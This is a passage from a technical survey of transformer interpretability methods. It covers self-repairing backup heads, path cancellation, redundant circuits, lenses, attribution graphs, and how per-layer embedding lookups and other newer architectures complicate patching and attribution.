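With $S$ as route A and $u$ as route B, this is the last column of the first table, calculated for every logit.

Gong and colleagues removed three heads and ranked the others by how much the size of their effect grew. This ranking placed a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads and caused similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The real backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, but that was too little for the usual scores to find them reliably.

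The method requires a known circuit to remove. The evidence for it is also weaker outside GPT-2. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit for copying repeated text better than random heads did, but they did better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

### Backups that were responding all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components, such as self-repairing heads, constantly respond to the signal that ablation removes and counterbalance it. In their view, ablation only exposes this response, whereas the term "backup" suggests a component that switches on after a failure.

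They tested this by changing a signal gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. For each pair of a true and a false statement, Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different points between their values on the two statements. They call the setting a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

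$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A component with negative $\gamma_r$ supports the verdict more as the signal weakens. If a component switched on only after a failure, its support would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines predicted the results at doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, though this doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

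Setting a neuron to zero can reverse or strengthen its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, far beyond the value for "false". On the false statement the dose is +5, so the ablation makes the neuron's signal for "false" five times as strong.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the dose test to the GPT-2 name circuit. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with Gong's results, because a head with a negative slope can still contribute positively in the intact model. Such a head supports the right name when the name movers are present and supports it more after they are gone.

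The claim that this one mechanism explains self-repair goes beyond the evidence. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task besides the GPT-2 circuit, and selected directions whose weights clearly favour or suppress words about truth. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both a release of suppression and a separate backup response in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup response grew, and heads that suppress the word being copied became less active. The researchers then hid the retrieval heads' direct output from selected later heads but left it in place elsewhere. The suppressing heads still increased their contribution, but the backups barely changed. So the backup response must depend on a less direct route, at least in that model.

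The rescaling in normalisation can also look like repair, but it seems to play only a small part in these cases. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they measured to it. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scale, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth.

These dependencies also affect ordinary patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others. In the GPT-2 name circuit, components whose importance depends on the state of others can look irrelevant or more important than they are.

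### Strong paths that add up to nothing

An ablation can have no effect even when there is no backup. *The Hydra Effect* compares two small causal models in which a component's value $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$. If $f = -x$, a later component erases what the earlier one writes, so $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ but becomes $u$ after an intervention on $x$, the later component repairs the damage and $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both models, but changing the input changes the output only in the second.

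Erasure differs slightly from the cancellation row of the first table, where B writes the same amount whether or not A is present. In erasure, B computes the negative of A's output, so removing A also removes the cancellation. A therefore looks irrelevant when only A is removed, but removing B reveals A's effect. Many current models may contain partial erasure, since neighbouring layers tend to cancel some of each other's output.

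Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure whole paths instead of components. For a path through neurons with activations $A^0, A^1, \ldots, A^L$, the contribution is

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\, \frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha ,$$

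where $\alpha$ moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output, and those of the paths through one neuron add up to that neuron's contribution. A neuron can therefore have a total of zero while one path through it adds 3 and another subtracts 3.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers found a neuron that was highly active on images of the digit 3 but hardly affected the score for "3". Its 16,384 paths through the next two layers made large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled out. These contributions were about as strong as those behind the neuron's clear effects on other digits, so weak connections don't explain the small total. They also give a search method that finds the strongest paths without listing them all, but they tested it on image and retina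 models, not on transformers.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also means that several minimal circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that such a circuit needs only one route from each OR gate. If a model has ten independent gates with two routes each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good minimal circuits, and a method that returns one of them in effect selects a route arbitrarily at each gate.

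In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. Using some prompts with common tokens and others with rare ones, they extracted 75 circuits by repeatedly removing the connections with the least measured effect. A circuit found with one group of tokens also worked on the others, even though the circuits for common and rare tokens looked different. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

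Circuits that differ in structure can differ in function too. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In those models, the same tests showed differences in both structure and function.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide the fact that it is missing connections. One common test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The researchers suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. That gives a stable core, but it could omit redundant connections. If A and B are redundant and the method picks A in half of the runs and B in the other half, neither appears in a majority.

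Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When they built circuits from whole heads and MLPs, using gradients to estimate each component's importance, the shared task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to a task, but the shared part covered only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit.

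Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLPs that the models use for almost everything, so low specificity alone isn't evidence of redundancy. Overlap also depends on the discovery method. For the same task, whole-component circuits from two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no common components and 1 means identical circuits. Circuits for two different tasks, found with the same gradient-based method, had an overlap of 0.56. Differences between published circuits may therefore reflect the discovery method more than the models or tasks.

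## What each design does to patching, lenses, attribution graphs and weight-based scores

Circuit analysis relies mainly on patching, lenses, attribution graphs and scores computed from the weights. Side pathways and extra streams affect each of these tools differently.

| Design | Complete intermediate state | What to patch together | Composition terms | What the logit lens omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
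| Standard stream | Streams at all positions | The stream alone | Query, key and value terms | What later components write |
| Per-layer embeddings (Gemma 4 E2B, E4B) | Streams and token identities, plus soft tokens for images and sound, and stored keys and values in the later layers | Stream, remaining lookups, and stored keys and values | All three remain; each layer adds a token-specific writer and a gate that reads the stream | Later lookups as well as later components |
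| Looked-up values (Bank of Values) | Streams and token identities | Stream and value rows | The value term is zero in layers with tables | Content that later heads will take from the tables |
| Word-sequence memory (Engram) | Streams and token identities up to the last memory module, then streams alone | Stream and retrieved vectors, up to the last module | All three remain; each module adds a writer and a gate | Later retrievals, up to the last module |
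| Several streams (mHC) | All streams at all positions | All the streams | Every term gains a coefficient from the read, write and mixing maps | Only later writes, if the lens adds the streams together |

Qasim and colleagues tested the first row on trained models. Most of the other entries are derivations from the published equations. They show what a method must account for, but not how large the error would be if it didn't.

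### Patching a single path

Path patching tests only what one component sends to another. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that includes this method. The procedure freezes the outputs of all attention heads, inserts a sender's output from another prompt, and records what then arrives at a receiver, such as one head's query. MLPs along the way can still respond to the change. If the researcher freezes them too, only the direct route through the residual stream remains.

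They tried this on the GPT-2 Small circuit for the prompt about Mary and John, using the inhibition heads as senders and the three name movers as receivers. Patching the queries of two name movers lowered the logit difference by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, while patching those of the third raised it by 4.9%. Patching the values had no measurable effect. Since the inhibition heads influence only where the name movers attend, this circuit could in principle work in a Bank of Values layer, which has no V-composition.

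In Gemma 4 E2B, freezing the heads and MLPs would no longer isolate the direct route. If the sender is in layer 5 and the receiver in layer 10, the per-layer additions of layers 5 to 9 lie between them. Their gates respond to the sender's changed output, which also changes the input to the receiver, so the researcher has to freeze these five additions as well. In an Engram model, this extra step is necessary only if a memory module lies between sender and receiver. With dynamic hyper-connections, the researcher also has to freeze the maps at every sublayer in between.

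### Lenses and later lookups

The logit lens always leaves out what later layers will add. In a model with lookups, some of what they add is token information that was available before the first layer ran. In the two-token toy model used earlier for per-layer embeddings, the lens shows a logit difference of −1 before the later layer in A's run, and the final difference is −1.5. The preference for A grows only because the model looks up A again, but this could be mistaken for the result of a late computation.

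A researcher could record the later lookups' writes in the same run and add them to the intermediate vector before decoding. If this closes most of the gap between the lens's prediction and the final one, the later layers contributed little else. The correction is imperfect in models with a gate, because the recorded writes also depend on what the later layers computed.

When a model has several streams, the natural version of the lens adds them together before decoding. In mHC, mixing preserves this sum, so the lens omits only what later layers write. Applying the lens to one stream would decode a vector that the model never decodes by itself.

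The Jacobian lens tries to account for the layers that the logit lens skips. Researchers measure how a small change in the stream after layer $\ell$ changes the final state, average this over many prompts, and get a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens then computes

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x) .$$

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has no lookups, by using them to edit the stream. Each lens assigns a direction to every word. In one task, the model saw a few examples followed by "Q: France" and had to answer "Paris". Adding the logit lens's direction for another capital at the last position made that capital the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 7 on. The Jacobian lens's direction did not reach 90% until layer 28. The Jacobian lens did better at exchanging one country for another at the country's own position.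 At layer 20, it produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for the logit lens.

Their other results show the risk of relying on lens readings alone. On antonym and translation prompts, swapping words along either lens's directions succeeded at most 7% of the time, while copying the whole stream vector from another prompt succeeded 80–88% of the time. The vector therefore held usable information that the lens directions didn't capture. In questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the state was readable at both the city and answer positions, but the model used it only at the city position.

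The Jacobian lens doesn't solve the problem of later lookups, because a derivative measures only what changes with the stream. In the toy model the final state is $x + 0.5\,E[t]$, so its Jacobian is the identity, and both lenses miss the term $0.5\,E[t]$. If there is a gate, the Jacobian includes the stream's average effect on it, but still not the content that enters when the stream stays the same. One could add a correction for each token,

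$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(J_\ell\, x + b_\ell[t]\big),$$

where $b_\ell[t]$ is the average contribution of the later lookups for token $t$. This is a derivation that still needs testing on a trained model.

### Uneven gains in Gemma 4 31B

The final normalisation can distort a Jacobian lens even without side pathways. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned gain $\gamma$. Suppose one entry has a gain of 1 and another has a gain of 1/30. The second entry has to change 30 times as much to have the same effect on the logits, so an analysis that uses $W_U J_\ell$ without the gain overstates its importance 30-fold, or 900-fold in a measure based on squared size.

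An informal, unfinished analysis of Gemma 4 31B had this problem. Some directions had gains about 30 times smaller than others. Leaving out the gains made a few directions seem to account for nearly all of each layer's influence, but steering the model along them had little effect. Including the gains, as in $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,J_\ell$, gave more plausible results.

The result doesn't cover per-layer embeddings, because the 31B model has none. Anyone building a Jacobian lens for E2B or E4B would have to account for the later lookups and check for uneven gains.

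### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph maps the main steps behind one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the method replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, the kind of network Turner and colleagues used in their one-layer model.

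This version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

$a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises reconstruction errors, and also penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at once. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active per token.

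Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Its most probable next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes both easy tokens and mistakes, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different.

To study a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model with two changes:

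1. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run.

The corrections guarantee that the outputs match the original model's exactly, but the two models can still produce them by different mechanisms. The advantage is that every direct connection between two features is now linear.

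The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. The error nodes stand for the corrections in step 1 and have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t} ,$$

where $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ adds up all paths to the target through the stream and the frozen attention heads. An embedding or error node has one output vector $v$, so its edge is simply $v^\top J\, W_{enc,t}$.

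The edges into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.3 from a token embedding, 1.2 and −0.4 from two earlier features, and 0.2 from an error node. Its input is 1.3, so it is active.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and sum over paths of all lengths:

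$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Keeping only nodes and edges with enough influence on the logits typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to the answer. Suppressing the features for one of these words in the original model weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicts.

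Broader tests give the graphs more moderate support. One feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged more with each layer.

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attends where it does. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the central step of the induction circuit, which is that the head attends to that position because "Aunt" came before it.

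### A source node for each lookup

None of the four node types covers a vector that is looked up in a table and added to the residual stream at a later layer. A fifth type could be based on the formula for embedding edges. The construction here is derived from the published equations, and whether it is useful on a trained model is still unknown.

In Gemma 4, let $z_i^k$ be the per-layer addition at position $i$ in layer $k$. With its gate and normalisation denominators frozen, it is linear in the looked-up content and can serve as the output vector of a new source node:

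$$A_{(i,k) \to t} = \big(z_i^k\big)^\top J_{k \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t} .$$

The node differs from an ordinary embedding only in that it starts at layer $k$. The calculation of $J$ also has to treat the gates as constants, or it will add paths that run through them. For text, one node per token and layer is enough, because both the table entry and the projected embedding depend only on the token. At image and audio positions, the projected embedding depends on the input itself, so the researcher should keep it separate from the table entry.

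A ten-token prompt in E2B would need 350 of these nodes. Because the later layers reuse stored keys and values, only 161 of the nodes can influence the next prediction: 14 at each of the nine earlier positions and all 35 at the last. This is manageable compared with the roughly 100 active features per token in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs. A researcher could also group all the lookups for a token into one node for display.

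Without these nodes, the graph's edges would no longer add up to the feature's full input. Suppose a lookup contributes another 0.5 to the feature in the example above. The feature's real input would be 1.8, but the visible edges would still sum to 1.3. Comparing these totals would reveal that a source is missing, but the influence scores would not, because they scale the visible edges to add up to 1. The largest edge would seem to supply 57% of the total absolute input, when its real share is 46%.

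Other designs need different nodes:

- **Bank of Values:** each token needs a node in every layer with a table. In those layers, attention creates no edges from earlier features at one position to features at another. This makes the graph simpler, but the standard graph doesn't explain the changes in attention through which context still acts.
- **Engram:** each position needs one node per memory module, labelled with the retrieved words, instead of one for each of the 16 shared rows.
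- **STEM:** a transcoder that gets only the stream would have to infer the token, so it would be better to provide the token's identity as a second input.
- **Several streams:** no new source is necessary, but $J$ has to include the frozen read, write and mixing maps.

### Freezing the gate or explaining it

Freezing a gate makes the source node exact for one prompt but leaves out how context influences the lookup. Suppose a lookup supplies 2 units to a target when its gate is fully open. With the gate at 0.9, the edge is 1.8. Without an earlier feature F, the gate would be 0.4 and the lookup would supply 0.8. In the graph with a frozen gate, F has no connection to the target through this lookup, although 1.0 of the 1.8 units depends on F.

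Adding an edge of 1.0 from F would count part of the contribution twice and raise the total to 2.8. It is better to give the gate its own node, with edges from earlier features. These edges explain the gate value but are not included in the target's sum.

Explaining the gates is much more practical in Engram than in Gemma 4, because Engram has far fewer of them. In Gemma 4 E2B, a fixed matrix maps the stream to the input of each gate value, so the contributions of earlier features to that input add up exactly. But each of the 35 layers has 256 gate values, which makes 8,960 for every position, and most would need pruning. Engram-27B has only eight gates per token, and the stream's contributions to them also add up if the normalisation scale and retrieved key are frozen.

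Freezing the gate is enough to identify which sources supplied the content of an answer, but the gate may be the main reason a word had different effects in two texts.

### Scores computed from weights

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. To find connections that hold across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues calculate virtual weights between transcoder features. Many of the largest weights connect features that have no clear relation to each other, the interference problem that Turner and colleagues studied in their small model. One correction uses how often the features are active together:

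$$V_{st}^{\text{adj}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

The adjusted weight is large only if the source $s$ tends to be active when the target $t$ is. This removes many meaningless connections but also hides inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero.

For a lookup without a gate, the source's activation is 1 where the token occurs and 0 elsewhere, so the correction factor is the share of the target's total activation that falls on that token. Suppose a feature has a virtual weight of 5 from a token that accounts for 0.1% of its activation, and 0.5 from a token that accounts for 40%. The adjusted weights are 0.005 and 0.2, so the connection with the smaller virtual weight is more important. Computing the factor for a gated lookup also requires the gate's values on real text.

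Composition scores must cover more components. In E2B, the matrix $U^\ell$ in each layer is an additional writer to the residual stream, and the gate matrix $G^\ell$ is an additional reader. A map of connections should also treat each head in a Bank of Values layer as a token source, like the embedding.

Scoring software must also handle the sharing layers in E2B and E4B, which have no key and value matrices of their own. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4 bridge*, which documents code for converting Gemma 4 models, lists a special mapping for this case.

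### What current software covers

The largest public collections of interpretability models do not cover these designs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, which shows what the activation contains. A transcoder reproduces the computation that turns an MLP's input into its output.

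Gemma Scope 2's transcoders come in versions with and without a linear shortcut, which adds $W_{skip}\,x$ to the features' output so that the features can describe the nonlinear part. According to McDougall and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page also describes them for the 4-billion-parameter model, but that text seems to come from a shared template. The collection doesn't include Gemma 3n or Gemma 4, the model families that use per-layer embeddings.

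Sparse autoencoders exist for the small Gemma 4 models. David Chanin's June 2026 release includes one for layer 17 of E2B with about 65,000 features, shown on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page. Neuronpedia also lists the release for the 31B model. In *gemma-loupe*, rhizomatous provides a complete set for E2B, trained on a billion tokens of English web text, with 49,152 features for each of the 35 layers.

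atawfeek's *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* adapts sparse autoencoders trained on the base E4B model to the instruction-tuned version. Without further training, the autoencoders scored −1,008, −268 and −69 at the three layers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. After about 25 million tokens of further training, they scored 0.81 to 0.87. This shows that features learned on a base model may not carry over to its chat version.

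The base autoencoders also did worse than expected on the base model itself. They scored 0.87–0.89 on short texts but only 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79 on longer ones. In each layer, 0.1% of the tokens caused more than half of the squared error, and without them the scores rose to about 0.90. These tokens don't have unusually long stream vectors. It would be easy to check whether they have unusual lookups.

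Neither rhizomatous nor atawfeek describes treating the per-layer input separately. Both record the stream at the end of each layer, after the model has added that input, so a feature can respond to the lookup as well as to what attention and the MLP wrote. A feature's input before its threshold is linear in the stream, so it can be split exactly by source. If a layer's lookup contributes $w \cdot z_i^{\ell} = 2$ to a feature with encoder direction $w$ and a total input of 3, two-thirds of the input comes from that lookup. The remaining third can still include lookups from earlier layers.

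The software gap is larger for attribution graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source version of the method, with nodes only for inputs, features, errors and logits. The transcoders it lists cover Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The library can load a model through TransformerLens, which needs code for each architecture, or through nnsight, which in this library supports all language models on Hugging Face. E2B might therefore load without changes once it has suitable transcoders, but the library as described would still need a node for the lookups.

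It is unclear whether TransformerLens or nnsight gives the per-layer input a standard name. MURANO has standard names for the stream and for the attention and MLP outputs, and keeps other module paths as the user writes them. Its direct logit attribution divides a logit among heads and MLPs and reports the remainder. In E2B, the remainder would presumably include the lookups' contributions, so a large one would be a reason to check for other routes. The viewer of Zahedi and colleagues splits a layer's output into the layer's input, the attention output and the MLP output, and would need a fourth part for E2B's lookups.

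### Can a side pathway make analysis easier?

Per-layer embedding lookups make some parts of the analysis easier. Each embedding's content is known when it enters the layer, while in a standard model, many earlier components may have changed or deleted the token information before it reaches a late layer. The number of possible sources is also small and fixed, whereas a search through transcoder features may involve millions.

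A lookup is also easier to ablate. Replacing a table row changes one source and leaves every earlier computation intact, whereas deleting a token's identity from the stream would require finding all the directions that carry it. The Bank of Values removes one kind of connection, V-composition, from its last layers.

These advantages depend on including the lookups in the analysis from the start. A method that treats the stream as complete may attribute their effects to later layers, and ablating two redundant routes one at a time can make both look unimportant, as the planted bypass showed. Knowing a lookup's content helps less when a gate with 256 values reshapes it in every text, or when unrelated phrases share rows. Switching the lookups off measures only what the trained model relies on, as with E4B's table.

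Lookups probably make it easier to trace where information came from, once the software represents them. But they also add a gate or an attention pattern that researchers need to explain to find out how context changed that information. A researcher could measure how much this matters in E2B by building graphs with lookup nodes and calculating what share of the total influence on the logits comes from them. If the share is a few per cent, analyses that ignore the table may be good approximations, but if it is a third, they would be missing one of the model's main sources of information.
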